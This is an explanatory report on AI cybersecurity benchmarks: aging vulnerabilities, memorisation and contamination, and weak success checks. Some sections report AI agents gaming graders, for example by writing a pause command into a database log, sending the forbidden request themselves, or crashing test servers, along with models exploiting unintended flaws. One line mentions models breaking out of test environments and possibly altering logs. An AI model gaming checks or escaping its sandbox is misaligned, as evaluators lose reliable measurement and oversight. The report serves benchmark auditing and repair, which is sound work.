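GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve 30 of the challenges when given two attempts against an undefended target. 机器之心 reports that in matches, their success rates on the same 30 had fallen to 52%, 37% and 35% by the third round. The short rounds may account for some of the drop, but a defender who repairs the flaw also forces the attacker to find another way in. The format should also take longer to saturate, because a model's score depends on its opponents, which improve too.

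## Do old vulnerabilities still stand for today's software?

Vulnerability benchmarks, unlike contests, use programs that people rely on, but that advantage shrinks as the flaws age. The entries in SecBench.js stop in 2022, yet researchers still test new systems on it. *A Dual-Loop Agent Framework for Automated Vulnerability Reproduction* (2026), for example, used 387 of them.

Old vulnerabilities can inflate a model's score if the model has memorized the published exploits. Even without memorization, the score could mislead if old vulnerabilities were easier to exploit than current ones. The best evidence on whether they are comes from x.js, a continuously updated successor to SecBench.js that Afonso and colleagues described in October 2026.

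### How x.js collects and preserves vulnerabilities

x.js covers every SecBench.js class except ReDoS. Its main source is GitHub's advisory database. The researchers ignored advisories that GitHub's staff had not reviewed, because these often lack the list of affected versions.

They then matched the advisories with Snyk's records, mainly to find more PoCs. Of the advisories that appeared in both databases, 10.4% had a PoC only in Snyk's and 8.5% only in GitHub's. They also added 272 vulnerabilities from SecBench.js and VulcaN that the GitHub search had missed. For 111 of these, the GitHub advisory named the wrong class of flaw.

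This produced 1,738 candidates. The researchers excluded 122, which left 1,616 advisories, each with at least one runnable exploit, affecting 1,173 packages. If no database supplied a PoC, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one. So far, 1,159 advisories have exploits that pass both of the benchmark's main automatic checks, and the rest await manual inspection. About two-thirds of the 1,616 appear in neither older collection.

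To keep old packages installable, x.js runs its own copy of the npm registry. When someone first installs a vulnerable package, this registry saves the vulnerable version, the patched version and all their dependencies. A separate file lists the exact version of each package. Researchers can therefore rebuild the same target years later, even if npm has deleted some of those packages.

New advisories go through the same process. An AI agent writes an exploit, programs check it, and a person steps in only if it fails a check.

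### What changed between 2021 and 2026

Afonso and colleagues grouped 1,397 of the advisories by year of publication. The data for 2026 run only to July. The table gives medians, in lines of code.

| | 2021–2022 | 2026, counting every advisory | 2026, counting each package once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the vulnerable package | About 260–290 | 20,600 | 6,100 |
| Setup before the attack | 7–8 | 27 | 21 |
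| The attack itself | 3–4 | 7 | Not reported |
| Package code that the exploit runs | 18–21 | 63 | 47 |

Setup is the code that prepares the target, for example by starting a server or configuring a database. The attack is still short, but getting the software into a state where the attack can reach the flaw now takes considerably more work.

The two figures for package size in 2026 differ because a few large packages account for many of the advisories. If four small packages have one advisory each and a large application has five, the middle advisory belongs to the large application, but the middle package is small. In x.js, much of this effect comes from OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with 56 advisories in 2026. Without OpenClaw, the median falls from 20,600 to 10,900 lines, and it falls to 6,100 if every other package is also counted only once.

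The lower figure is more useful for a benchmark because 56 tasks in one application are not independent tests. The median for 2021–2022, counted the same way, was about 250 lines, so the typical vulnerable package has still grown about 24-fold.

The same classes of flaw also recur more often within a package than they used to. In 2026, 45% of the advisories (125 of 278) were for a class of flaw that developers had already patched in the same package. The share was between 1% and 10% in every year up to 2024, and 14% in 2025. OpenClaw accounts for 50 of the 125, but the share is still 34% without it. The new flaw may be in a different part of the code, so these are not necessarily old mistakes coming back.

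Repeats in AI agents and tools typically came 11 days after the previous advisory, while the median gap in other libraries was 2.8 years. Many of the repeats in those other libraries appeared between February and May 2026. Afonso and colleagues suggest that people may have been using AI to audit established libraries, and that coding agents may be introducing new flaws, but their data cannot confirm either explanation.

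### Changed software or changed reporting?

The figures describe packages with reported flaws, which are not a random sample of npm packages. The typical npm package may be no larger than before, and people may have started looking for flaws in larger ones.

Vulnerability reporting grew in 2026. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Agents on the Patch Path*, counted 10,492 reviewed advisories in GitHub's database for the year to late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. OpenClaw accounted for only 629 of them, so the growth was broad. Private vulnerability reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026).

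The surge cannot explain the whole trend, because the median package in x.js had already reached 2,400 lines in 2024. But it makes 2026 an unusual year and a poor basis for predicting 2027.

Small packages still have vulnerabilities too. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used AI models to search 3,915 open-source projects, most of them under 10,000 lines. Its report, *The Frontier AI Vulnerability Burst*, lists 2,836 flaws in 2,197 JavaScript and TypeScript projects. SecBench.js may therefore still represent the small packages that larger programs are built from, even if it no longer represents the flaws that people report.

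### What this does to a score on the older set

The vulnerabilities in SecBench.js are easier for a language model than those in recent advisories. A model can read all of a 250-line package and consider every function, but in a larger package it has to select which code to examine. LLMVD.js failed more often as packages grew.

A package's size alone would probably not stop a recent model from writing an exploit. At roughly ten tokens per line, a package of 6,100 lines is about 60,000 tokens, which GPT-5 models can easily take in at once. A longer path from the attacker's input to the flaw may be a greater difficulty, because the model has to understand more conditions along the way.

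Longer setup could matter just as much. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a system of AI agents that rebuilds vulnerable software from CVE records and exploits it. In 25 runs that the researchers read by hand, results varied mainly because the agents sometimes failed to get the software running. Once it was running, they usually produced a working exploit within a few retries. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) found a similar weakness in a test on 80 web vulnerabilities, where agents could often run exploit code but not trigger the flaw. Newer models probably handle both problems better.

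The effect on a score also depends on who does the setup. A benchmark based on x.js could give the model the prepared target, so it only has to write the short attack. The same vulnerability would be a much harder task if the model had to prepare the target itself.

PoCGen's success rate fell only from 71% on SecBench.js to 60% on advisories from 2025 and early January 2026, but the newer test left out harder cases. Simsek and colleagues started with 183 recent advisories and tested 126. They removed those that needed a particular server or another complex environment, along with some for other reasons, such as packages that were no longer on npm. If PoCGen had failed on all 57 removed advisories, its success rate would have been 42%. The true figure is probably higher, since some of the 57 could not have been tested at all, but the 60% applies mostly to recent flaws that resemble the old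 ones.

Patches have also grown, which affects tests that show the model the fix. The median patch in x.js had 17 to 48 changed lines in the years up to 2022 and 235 in 2026, or 112 when each package is counted once. Some of those lines are unrelated changes in the same release. A small patch shows the model almost exactly where the flaw is, but with a larger one the model has to work out which change matters.

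The rise in repeated flaws could increase or decrease scores. An earlier advisory for the same package shows a model what kind of mistake the package's developers tend to make, but the earlier patch may have blocked the easiest way to exploit the package.

This is indirect evidence that scores on SecBench.js overstate what models can do with current packages. Afonso and colleagues have not yet used x.js to score models by year, so nobody knows how large the effect is. A useful experiment would run one system on old and new entries under the same conditions, then compare packages of similar size. If the gap in scores between old and new entries disappeared in that comparison, package size would be the likely cause.

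A vulnerability's age alone is also a poor guide to how well it represents current software. Some of CyberGym's tasks are years older than x.js's newest entries, but many come from large projects still widely used, such as FFmpeg. An old flaw in FFmpeg may represent current software better than a 2022 flaw in a tiny npm package.

### Flaws that never reach a benchmark

Even an up-to-date benchmark contains only flaws that someone has found, reported and reproduced. *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (2019) uses Christey and Martin's list of four biases, which draws on their experience maintaining two well-known vulnerability databases. The biases concern which software people examine, which findings they publish, how a database divides findings into entries, and how accurately people analyse the findings. OpenClaw's 56 advisories show why the division into entries matters.

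The kinds of flaw people find depend on how they search. CyberGym relies on fuzzers, but only about 8% of the 14,090 flaws in Unit 42's search were of the kinds that fuzzers find easily. Most of the rest were logic mistakes, such as failing to check a user's permissions. This result partly reflects the projects searched, most of which were written in Go or JavaScript, where memory-safety flaws are rare.

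Only 85 of the 14,090 findings matched anything in public sources. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against undisclosed flaws, so it has an interest in a high count. But even if half of the findings were mistaken, only about 1% of the real flaws the search found in those projects would be in public sources.

People often think low-impact flaws aren't worth reporting, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) notes that some software makers do not register their flaws as CVEs, and that others mostly register severe ones. A benchmark could therefore contain many flaws from a careful developer and none from a careless one.

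Database staff then filter what arrives. Segal, Segal and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* that GitHub had reviewed 23,563 of 288,604 advisories, or 8.2%. Most of the others affect no package in a registry GitHub supports, so the low share is less worrying than it looks. For x.js, the filter mainly removes software that is not on npm anyway.

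A change in a database's scoring rules can also change which vulnerabilities a benchmark includes. CVE-Bench took only flaws with a critical severity score. NIST scored every vulnerability itself until April 2026, but it no longer routinely does so when the organisation that submitted the record has already provided a score. Anyone repeating CVE-Bench's selection today would depend more on scores from software makers, who may rate flaws in their own products differently from NIST.

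Finally, x.js excludes 122 advisories that do not fit its test. Of these, 37 were for versions no longer on npm, five were for versions that would not install, and six needed someone to operate a user interface. The other 74 were for packages that do no harm by themselves. One of these, shell-quote, prepares text for use in operating-system commands. A flaw in it lets an attacker insert a command into that text, but the damage occurs only when another program runs the text. Such flaws can be critical in practice, but x.js cannot test them without adding a second program.

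### A fixed set or a growing one

A fixed collection of vulnerabilities makes it possible to compare systems from different years, as SecBench.js did for Explode.js, PoCGen and LLMVD.js. The comparison becomes less useful as packages disappear and scores approach the maximum.

A benchmark that keeps adding new vulnerabilities stays closer to current software, but its scores from different dates are not directly comparable. If a model scores 60% on x.js in 2026 and its successor scores 60% in 2027, the successor may well be better, because it may have faced harder tasks.

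x.js makes a compromise possible because it records which entries came from the older collections and links each to its dated advisory. A researcher can score a model on the old entries for comparison and on the newest ones for currency. Afonso and colleagues recommend reporting results by publication year, package and class of flaw. Reporting by package would also stop OpenClaw from dominating the result for 2026.

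Using only the 1,159 fully validated advisories would simplify scoring but could bring back some of the old bias. One of the automatic checks traces the attacker's input through the code. The researchers inspected 30 exploits for which this check had found no route, and in 16 cases it had timed out, which probably happens more often in large packages. Code injection would also be under-represented, since only 94 of its 203 advisories have passed both checks.

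A benchmark that keeps adding vulnerabilities is only as current as its source. GitHub has struggled to keep up with the surge in reports, and by May a significant share of new advisories were taking several weeks to review. The delay hardly affects comparisons between years, but it is a problem for anyone who needs flaws from the past month.

Old exploits remain useful for checking whether a flaw has been fixed. Afonso and colleagues took the 94 exploits that still worked on supposedly patched versions and ran them on the latest version of each package. Two packages, each with more than 500,000 downloads a week, were still exploitable, although their advisories listed the latest version as safe.

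## Are models solving the tasks or remembering published answers?

Another drawback of testing models on old vulnerabilities is that the exploits have often been public for years. The SecBench.js exploits, for example, were online before GPT-5 mini's knowledge cutoff. A model that reproduces a published exploit from memory gets the same score as one that works it out. Researchers call it contamination when a model has encountered a test's tasks or answers, either in training or during the test itself.

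AI developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders usually cannot check whether it contained a particular exploit. Researchers instead compare scores on older and newer vulnerabilities, disguise the tasks, or use tasks that no model can have seen. The results so far suggest that models do much more than repeat published exploits, although memory may have helped.

### How an answer can reach a model

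A model is most directly able to remember an answer when its training data contains the exploit, even if not as an exact copy. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) cites an experiment in which a fairly small model performed about as well as GPT-4 after training on reworded test questions. A search of the training data for the original wording would have missed those questions. An exploit rewritten in another programming language, or explained step by step in a blog post, could have the same effect.

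A remembered exploit does not always pass the test unchanged. PoCGen's success checks differ from those of SecBench.js, so a model sometimes has to produce a different effect from the published one. For example, the published exploit for gitblame would have failed PoCGen's check. ExploitGym's flags and ExploitBench's random challenges make copying even harder. However, a model that remembers where the flaw is and how to reach it has much less left to work out.

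The training data may contain the advisory, the patch or a discussion of the flaw even if it contains no exploit. Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret does not prevent this, because the flaws come from public records. Angulo and colleagues name cybersecurity as one of the fields where this is common.

Remembering a published advisory adds little in a one-day test, because the model receives the advisory anyway. In a zero-day test, it can defeat the purpose of withholding the advisory. A model that recognises an old version of lodash, for example, may recall which function was at fault instead of having to search for the flaw. Remembered advisories may partly explain why LLMVD.js, which received no advisories, slightly outperformed PoCGen on SecBench.js.

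Finally, an agent can find the answer during the test. The program's version history may include the later fix, or the benchmark's builders may have left a solution in a configuration file. An agent with internet access can search for the CVE record and find a published exploit. The usual safeguards are to delete the history, block the network and read the logs afterwards. Angulo and colleagues do not count an instruction to avoid looking for answers as a safeguard, because it relies on the agent to obey. A model that breaks out of its test environment, as some did in July 2026, may be able to alter the logs.

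This last route depends on how someone runs the test. One laboratory may block internet access while another allows it, so a benchmark's builders cannot guarantee that other people's scores are free of contamination. Angulo and colleagues argue that anyone who publishes a score should report what they did to prevent contamination, and should write "unknown" where they cannot tell.

Their list also includes questions about events that happened before the model's cutoff, which matter mostly for forecasting tests, and new tasks that follow a familiar pattern. Many path traversal exploits look alike, for instance, so a model may solve a new one by recognising the type. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the claim the score is meant to support. Recognising common mistakes is a real skill that human experts also rely on, but it is poor evidence that a model could devise a new kind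 of attack.

Angulo and colleagues had two people outside their team examine 41 documents, about half from AI organisations and half research papers on evaluation. None of the documents addressed all five types of contamination. The two readers often disagreed about individual items, so the more detailed counts are less reliable.

### Scores before and after the cutoff

A model cannot have memorized an exploit first published after its knowledge cutoff. If it does much worse on newer vulnerabilities, memorization may partly explain its better results on older ones.

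PoCGen produced valid exploits for 395 of 560 SecBench.js entries (70.5%), but for only 76 of 126 advisories from January 2025 to early January 2026 (60.3%). The newer advisories appeared at least seven months after GPT-5 mini's cutoff of 31 May 2024.

The difference is 10.2 percentage points, but both rates come from limited samples. The variance of a success rate *p* measured on *n* tasks is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*:

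- SecBench.js: 0.705 × 0.295 / 560 = 0.00037
- Recent advisories: 0.603 × 0.397 / 126 = 0.00190

The variances add up to 0.00227. The standard error of the difference is the square root of this, 0.048, or 4.8 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 9.3 points, either way, so the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller sample. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points would require about 850 recent vulnerabilities, roughly three times as many as x.js has from 2026.

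Even a precisely measured gap in scores would not reflect memory alone, because the two sets differ in other ways. Recent vulnerable packages are much larger, which probably makes them harder. The mix of flaws may also differ. On SecBench.js, PoCGen succeeded on more than 79% of the path traversal and command injection entries, so its score would be lower on a set with fewer of these, even if memory played no part.

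Other differences between the two sets could hide an effect of memory. The recent set left out vulnerabilities that needed a complex environment, so the remaining ones were probably easier. The recent advisories may also have been more informative. PoCGen solved 76 of the 126 recent vulnerabilities, and 70 of those came with a PoC, so at least 56% of the recent advisories had one, compared with 32% of the SecBench.js entries. In the main test, the researchers removed any PoC before giving the advisory to the model, but people who include a PoC may also describe the flaw more fully.

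Simsek and colleagues give another reason to doubt that the model was simply recalling published exploits. Mini-SWE-Agent used the same model as PoCGen, so it should have done about as well if recall were enough, yet it succeeded on only 28% of its sample. With the advisories but without its traced paths, PoCGen solved only 115 of the 560 entries (21%), whereas a model that had memorized the exploits would not have needed the paths. This is good evidence that GPT-5 mini did not recite most of its answers. It does not rule out partial memory, since a traced path might help a model recall an exploit that it could not produce unaided.

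PoCGen's 60% success rate on recent advisories is more informative than the gap, because GPT-5 mini had almost certainly not seen those advisories in training.

The qualification "almost certainly" is needed because a CVE record is not always the first public sign of a flaw. In *CheckerBench*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the dates for 300 tasks based on known vulnerabilities. For 48 of them, the CVE record mentions an earlier public event. In one case, the developers of the Go library ebpf merged a fix on 27 May 2026, a week before the CVE record appeared on 3 June. A model trained on data from that week could have seen the patch, even though the CVE date would make the vulnerability look new. The year in a CVE number is an even worse guide to when a flaw became public. The parse-uri flaw has a number from 2024, but its advisory came out in January 2025. The seven-month margin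 in PoCGen's test makes such leaks unlikely, though not impossible.

A larger gap appears in OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39.0% on 20 newer flaws in the same engine, V8. Many of the ExploitBench flaws probably had published exploits, so memory could have helped. But a published exploit also shows that a flaw can be exploited, and some of the newer flaws may not be exploitable. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

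### Why two other cutoff comparisons settle little

*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7, and found that they did not consistently do better on tasks involving CVE records published before their cutoff than on the other tasks. The benchmark contains 12 vulnerable web systems and divides an attack into stages, such as finding weaknesses, choosing which to attack and writing the exploit. The model starts each stage from the experts' correct answer to the previous one, so an early mistake does not affect later scores.

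The table gives the range of scores across the nine models, where 1 is the maximum. Each stage has its own measure, so scores cannot be compared across rows.

| Stage | CVE records from before the cutoff | All other flaws | Models that did better on the older CVE records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding possible weaknesses | 0.12–0.52 | 0.00–0.33 | 9 of 9 |
| Discarding those that do not apply | 0.42–0.80 | 0.14–0.77 | 7 of 9 |
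| Choosing what to attack next | 0.34–0.54 | 0.16–0.47 | 7 of 9 |
| Writing an exploit that works | 0.00–0.13 | 0.29–0.75 | 0 of 9 |
| Repairing an exploit that contains errors | 0.38–0.69 | 0.58–0.90 | 1 of 9 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that exposure to public vulnerability information had only a limited effect. The models had no advantage on older flaws across all the stages, but every model was better at finding older flaws than newer ones and worse at exploiting them.

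The likely reason is that the two groups differ in the kinds of flaws they contain as well as in age. The second group includes all 83 of the benchmark's weaknesses that have no public CVE record, such as weak passwords and configuration mistakes. For Claude 3.7, only 13 of the group's 96 flaws have CVE records from after the model's cutoff.

Both results could have occurred without any effect of memory. To find weaknesses, the models wrote search queries that a program then ran on the live web. CVE records are easy to find this way because they follow a standard format. The models identified only about 17% of the weaknesses without a CVE number. Weak passwords and configuration mistakes, however, may be easier to exploit. The models also received details of each flaw before writing an exploit, so remembering them would have added little.

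PentestEval is therefore weak evidence either way. Comparing only the CVE records from before and after a model's cutoff would be fairer, but few of them date from after the newer models' cutoffs.

The same shortage affects KEX-bench, which Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*. The benchmark contains 45 tasks based on 40 flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. To pass a task, an agent has to turn a flaw into a particular primitive, such as writing a given value to a given address in kernel memory.

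Only three of the 40 flaws became public after the cutoff of any model with a known date, and only one did for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Across all combinations of model and harness, the three flaws produced 16 results, 13 of them on Windows, where success rates were much lower. Jang and colleagues decided not to calculate a success rate from these results, because it would have counted the same three flaws repeatedly and mixed the effect of a flaw's age with that of the operating system. This was the right decision, because the 16 results provide little more information than a sample of three.

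### What random targets prevent

KEX-bench also guards against memorized answers by picking a new secret value or a new target in the kernel's memory for each run. An exploit that reuses a fixed answer from an earlier run will fail. When Jang and colleagues replayed such exploits on Linux, the success check rejected all of them. They also turned off the agents' web search.

Random targets prevent a model from copying a final answer, but it may still have memorized how an exploit works. Some of the Linux flaws came from a public Google repository that includes exploits. A model that had memorized one of these exploits could adapt it to the new target and avoid most of the difficult reasoning.

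The benchmark gives some indication of how much published material helps. Jang and colleagues ran every task with and without a reference PoC, in 11 combinations of model and harness. In both cases, the agents received a description of the flaw and the patch.

| | Without a PoC | With a PoC |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 combinations | 37 of 495 (7.5%) | 113 of 495 (22.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best model, in Claude Code | 15 of 45 (33%) | 31 of 45 (69%) |

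Giving the models the PoCs tripled the overall success rate and doubled the best model's. The PoCs should have made little difference if the models had already memorized them, so the models either had not memorized most of them or could not recall them when needed.

The results also show that knowing a PoC is often not enough, since agents that were given one still failed more than three-quarters of the time. Having seen the same PoC in training would presumably help less. A memorized exploit could help more, because it shows how to get from the crash to the primitive, which is where many of the agents failed.

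### Disguising familiar tasks

Another way to test for memorisation is to change a task so that a model is less likely to recognise it, while keeping the difficulty the same. Unlike a cutoff comparison, this method uses the same vulnerabilities in the original and changed tasks, so differences in package size or type of flaw cannot explain the result.

Ni, Christodorescu and Jia ran a test of this kind with LLMVD.js. After the renaming, the system lost only one of its 108 valid exploits. This suggests that it did not depend on recognising names, although it could still have recognised the structure of the code.

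He et al. also measured whether the models recognised the vulnerabilities. Their benchmark, CheckerBench, covers a related task in which an agent writes a checker, a program that searches code for a particular kind of flaw. The agent receives the patch, and its checker should raise an alarm on the vulnerable code but not on the fixed code. Almost all of the CVE records were older than the models, so results could not be compared for vulnerabilities published before and after a model's training cutoff. Only three of the 300 were published after the release of Claude Opus 4.8, for example, and none after the release of GPT-5.6.

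The researchers selected 100 tasks and prepared three versions of each: the original, a second with reworded instructions but the same code, and a third that also renamed internal functions and variables and removed other clues to the program's identity. They designed the changes to preserve how the program worked, and hid the original version history from the agents.

In a separate test of recognition, each model received only the vulnerable code, with no tools, and was asked for the CVE number. It was told to answer "unknown" unless it recognised that specific case.

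| Version | Success, Claude Opus 4.8 | Success, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Correct CVE number, Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct CVE number, DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43% | 55% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Reworded | 42% | 54% | 10% | 8% |
| Reworded and renamed | 39% | 52% | 1% | 1% |

Renaming almost eliminated recognition, which fell by 9 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Their success rates fell by only 3 and 2 points, respectively. He et al. take this as a sign that recognising a familiar vulnerability brings only limited gains.

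That is reasonable for the average score, but the effect on familiar tasks could be much larger. Before the renaming, Claude Opus 4.8 could name the CVE in only ten of the 100 cases, and afterwards it could name only one. If the three lost successes were all among the nine cases it no longer recognised, memory would have decided the outcome in a third of them. The averages do not show whether this happened, but if it did, a benchmark with more famous vulnerabilities might be affected much more.

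Chance is also a problem, because He and colleagues ran each version only once per model. Suppose a model solved only the reworded version of 12 of the 100 tasks and only the renamed version of 9 others. The 95% interval for the difference in success rates would then run from about −6 to +12 percentage points. They had decided in advance to call the effect small only if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero. Running each version several times would help separate the effect of renaming from ordinary variation.

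A model that fails to name the CVE may still have read about the flaw and remembered the technique but not the number. The results also come from writing checkers with access to the patch. Memory could matter more for writing exploits, where a published solution contains more of the answer.

Disguising a task can also make it harder for reasons unrelated to memory, so a lower score on a disguised task doesn't prove memorization. Programmers choose names to explain what code does, and removing those names takes away legitimate clues. LLMVD.js failed on the renamed copy of lodash for this reason.

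### New and private tasks

The clearest evidence that models can do more than repeat published answers is that they have found flaws nobody had reported. GPT-5 found 22 such flaws in the projects that OSS-Fuzz tests. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands in browsers and operating systems, according to an Anthropic account cited by Jang and colleagues. The vulnerable code may have been in the training data, but there was no advisory or exploit for the models to remember.

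Discoveries like these do not give a success rate, because nobody knows how many flaws there were to find. Finding a flaw is also different from exploiting it. A benchmark needs known flaws to measure a rate, so researchers try to use very recent ones, whose answers are less likely to be in the models' training data.

SCONE-bench, which tests attacks on smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain and often control money), includes 12 exploits from after January 2026. A model whose training data ends before then is unlikely to have memorized them. But if a model solved six of the 12, the 95% interval for its success rate would run from about 25% to 75%. These tasks can therefore show that a model can exploit new contracts, but not whether it does slightly worse on them than on older ones.

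Recent tasks also become less useful as newer models are trained on later data. A vulnerability from February 2026 is too recent to be in the training data of a model with a January cutoff, but it may be in its successor's. In KEX-bench, three vulnerabilities were new to models with cutoffs in January or February 2025, but only one was new to models with an August 2025 cutoff.

N-Day-Bench refreshes its tasks every month, which keeps at least some of them newer than the models' training data but makes scores from different months harder to compare. An agent could still look up the answer during the test, because by the time a recent vulnerability becomes a benchmark task, the advisory and patch are usually online, and someone may have published an exploit. A monthly benchmark therefore needs to block internet access and remove later versions of the code.

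BB Arena uses private labs, which are practice systems with deliberate vulnerabilities. If the labs' creators invented the flaws, there is no public advisory or patch for a model to have memorized, whereas even private tasks built from CVE records have public information about the flaw. However, invented flaws, like those in capture-the-flag contests, may be less realistic.

Outsiders also cannot inspect private labs for mistakes or check how closely they resemble public ones. This matters for BB Arena because its maker sells training labs and so has a commercial interest in presenting labs as a good measure of skill. If the private labs resemble the ones it sells, a model may also have learned the usual patterns from solutions that customers posted online.

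## Can a model score without exploiting the intended vulnerability?

A model that has memorized nothing can still pass a test without writing the intended exploit. The success check may accept something that is not an attack. The submitted exploit may produce the expected effect without involving the vulnerable program. The model may also exploit a different flaw, or find the answer somewhere and copy it. Researchers have documented all of these problems, and the remedies differ.

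### A word in a database log

The best-documented weak check was in CVE-Bench. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which is based on two conditions and is meant for people who build or use tests of AI agents. A test has task validity if an agent can solve each task only by using the skill the researchers want to measure. It has outcome validity if the check passes only when the agent has solved the task.

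The researchers applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven had faults in task validity and seven in outcome validity. In one customer-service test, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the correct response to an impossible request was to leave the bookings unchanged.

The researchers also used the checklist to audit CVE-Bench, which several of them had built. Some of its tasks involve time-based SQL injection, in which the attacker cannot see the database's contents but infers them from how long the database takes to answer. The grader searched the database's log for a command that makes the database pause. But the log records the whole query, including any part the database never runs, so an agent could pass without learning anything from the database.

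A second fault affected attacks in which the agent had to make the application contact a forbidden address. The grader checked only that a request had arrived, so agents could pass by sending one themselves. The researchers noticed the fault because an agent using GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been hard for it.

Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe how they repaired these and several smaller faults:

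| Fault in the original version | Change in version 2.0 | Tasks affected | Fall in success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause command in the log counted as an attack on the database | The agent has to extract data from a particular column | 9 | Up to 32.5 points |
| Any request to the forbidden address counted | The address accepts requests only from the application | 3 | Up to 10 points |
| A failed login counted as a success | The grader no longer counts it | 2 | Not reported |
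| An administrator's page opened without a password | The shortcut is closed | 1 | Not reported |
| Three flaws shared one version of an application, so an agent could solve all three tasks at once | Each task restricts the routes that belong to the others | 3 | Not reported |

The reported falls of 32.5 and 10 points are too large for the repaired tasks alone to explain, since nine tasks are 22.5% of the benchmark's 40 and three are 7.5%. Chance differences between runs might explain the excess, or the researchers may have calculated the percentages on fewer tasks. No agent scored above 25% at launch, so the audited runs also cannot be the ones published then. The inflation was clearly large, but subtracting 32.5 points from an old score would not reliably correct it.

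Some of the launch scores were probably too high. T-Agent relied on a tool that automatically tests for SQL injection, and such tools often try pause commands, so the agent could have passed by accident.

Version 2.1 followed in January 2026, according to the benchmark directory Steel. It replaced the goal of uploading a file with running code on the server, which is a clearer sign of control because an uploaded file may do nothing. Fan and colleagues tested Kimi-K2.5 on this version, so the model faced stricter checks than GPT-4o had at launch. The real improvement between the two models is therefore probably larger than their scores suggest.

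A check can also be accurate but too broad. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used an AI tool to search its old test logs for this kind of problem, and people confirmed the cases it found. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that in at least 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's own version of CVE-Bench, which has both public and private tasks, an agent succeeded by overloading the server until it crashed, without exploiting the flaw in the CVE record. The grader correctly detected that the server had stopped responding, but overloading a small test server requires no vulnerability and little skill.

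The 4.8% is a share of all attempts, so the share of successes that were false is larger. For a model that succeeded in 20% of its attempts, it would be about a quarter. CAISI found such cases with five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4, and often several models found the same loophole in the same task. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, stating the rules clearly in the prompt and reading the transcripts. Limiting traffic to the server would probably work better here than a rule, because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying.

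### Exploits that stage the effect

SecBench.js tests for command injection by checking whether a certain file has appeared. An exploit could pass that check by creating the file itself, without exploiting the vulnerability. Afonso and colleagues consider this a particular risk when language models write the exploits, because a model's exploit may satisfy a check without doing what the check was meant to detect.

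Every exploit in x.js therefore has separate parts for setup, attack, checking and clean-up. The setup may create files or start a server, because it stands in for the application around the package. The attack has to work through the functions that the package offers to outsiders. Four rules then decide whether the exploit is valid:

| Rule | How x.js tests it | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's data reaches a dangerous operation | A program marks the attacker's input and follows it through the package | Effects unrelated to the reported class of flaw |
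| A checked effect follows | The operation has to produce the effect, and the exploit's own check has to confirm it | Input that reaches the operation but does no harm |
| The exploit uses no forbidden capability | A program records which sensitive functions the attack and the check call | Effects that the exploit produces by itself |
| The check fails before the attack | The check runs once after setup and again after the attack | Checks that would pass whatever happened |

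The forbidden capabilities depend on the type of vulnerability. A command-injection exploit is not allowed to run a system command directly. A path traversal exploit is not allowed to read files, write files or run commands, because any of these could reach the target file without going through the package. No exploit is allowed to run text as code, since that could imitate every other effect.

An exploit can satisfy most of the rules without using the intended vulnerability. For example, it might call the package as a decoy and then run the command directly. The file would be missing before the attack and present afterwards, as the check requires, but the exploit would have used a forbidden capability.

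To test the rules, Afonso and colleagues checked a random sample of about a tenth of the decisions by hand. All 100 accepted exploits in the sample were valid, so the true error rate is unlikely to exceed about 3%, or about 35 of the 1,159 accepted advisories.

The researchers also inspected 10 of the 81 exploits that had a route to a dangerous operation but broke the rule on capabilities. Nine were invalid. The program had wrongly rejected the tenth because a harmless text-matching function had the same name as one that runs commands, an error the researchers have since corrected. With only ten cases, the 95% interval for the share of correct rejections runs from about 60% to 98%. If the rate is near 90%, the rule caught roughly 73 invalid exploits among the 1,240 with a route, or about 6%. A benchmark that checked only the route and the effect might have accepted many of these.

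The rule about the attacker's data makes more mistakes, all of them failures to confirm a valid exploit. In all 30 sampled cases where the program found no route, the exploit was valid, and the cause was a limit of the analysis or an error in its inputs. Besides the timeouts, seven exploits reached code that the program could not follow because it was already compiled, three made the analysis crash, and three had an advisory that named the wrong class of flaw.

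This caution suits a collection of reference exploits, where a false entry does more harm than a missing one. It is less suitable for testing language models, because a model could lose marks for a valid exploit in a large package. PoCGen checks that the vulnerable function was running when the effect occurred and then, unlike x.js, relies on a language model to judge whether the exploit triggered the reported flaw. This method can accept exploits that a route-tracing program would fail to trace, but the model can also misjudge them.

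### A real exploit of a different flaw

Wang and colleagues count an ExploitGym flag as a success only if an AI judge decides that the model used the intended flaw. For most models, this makes a large difference:

| Model | Flags captured | Through the intended flaw | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 57% |
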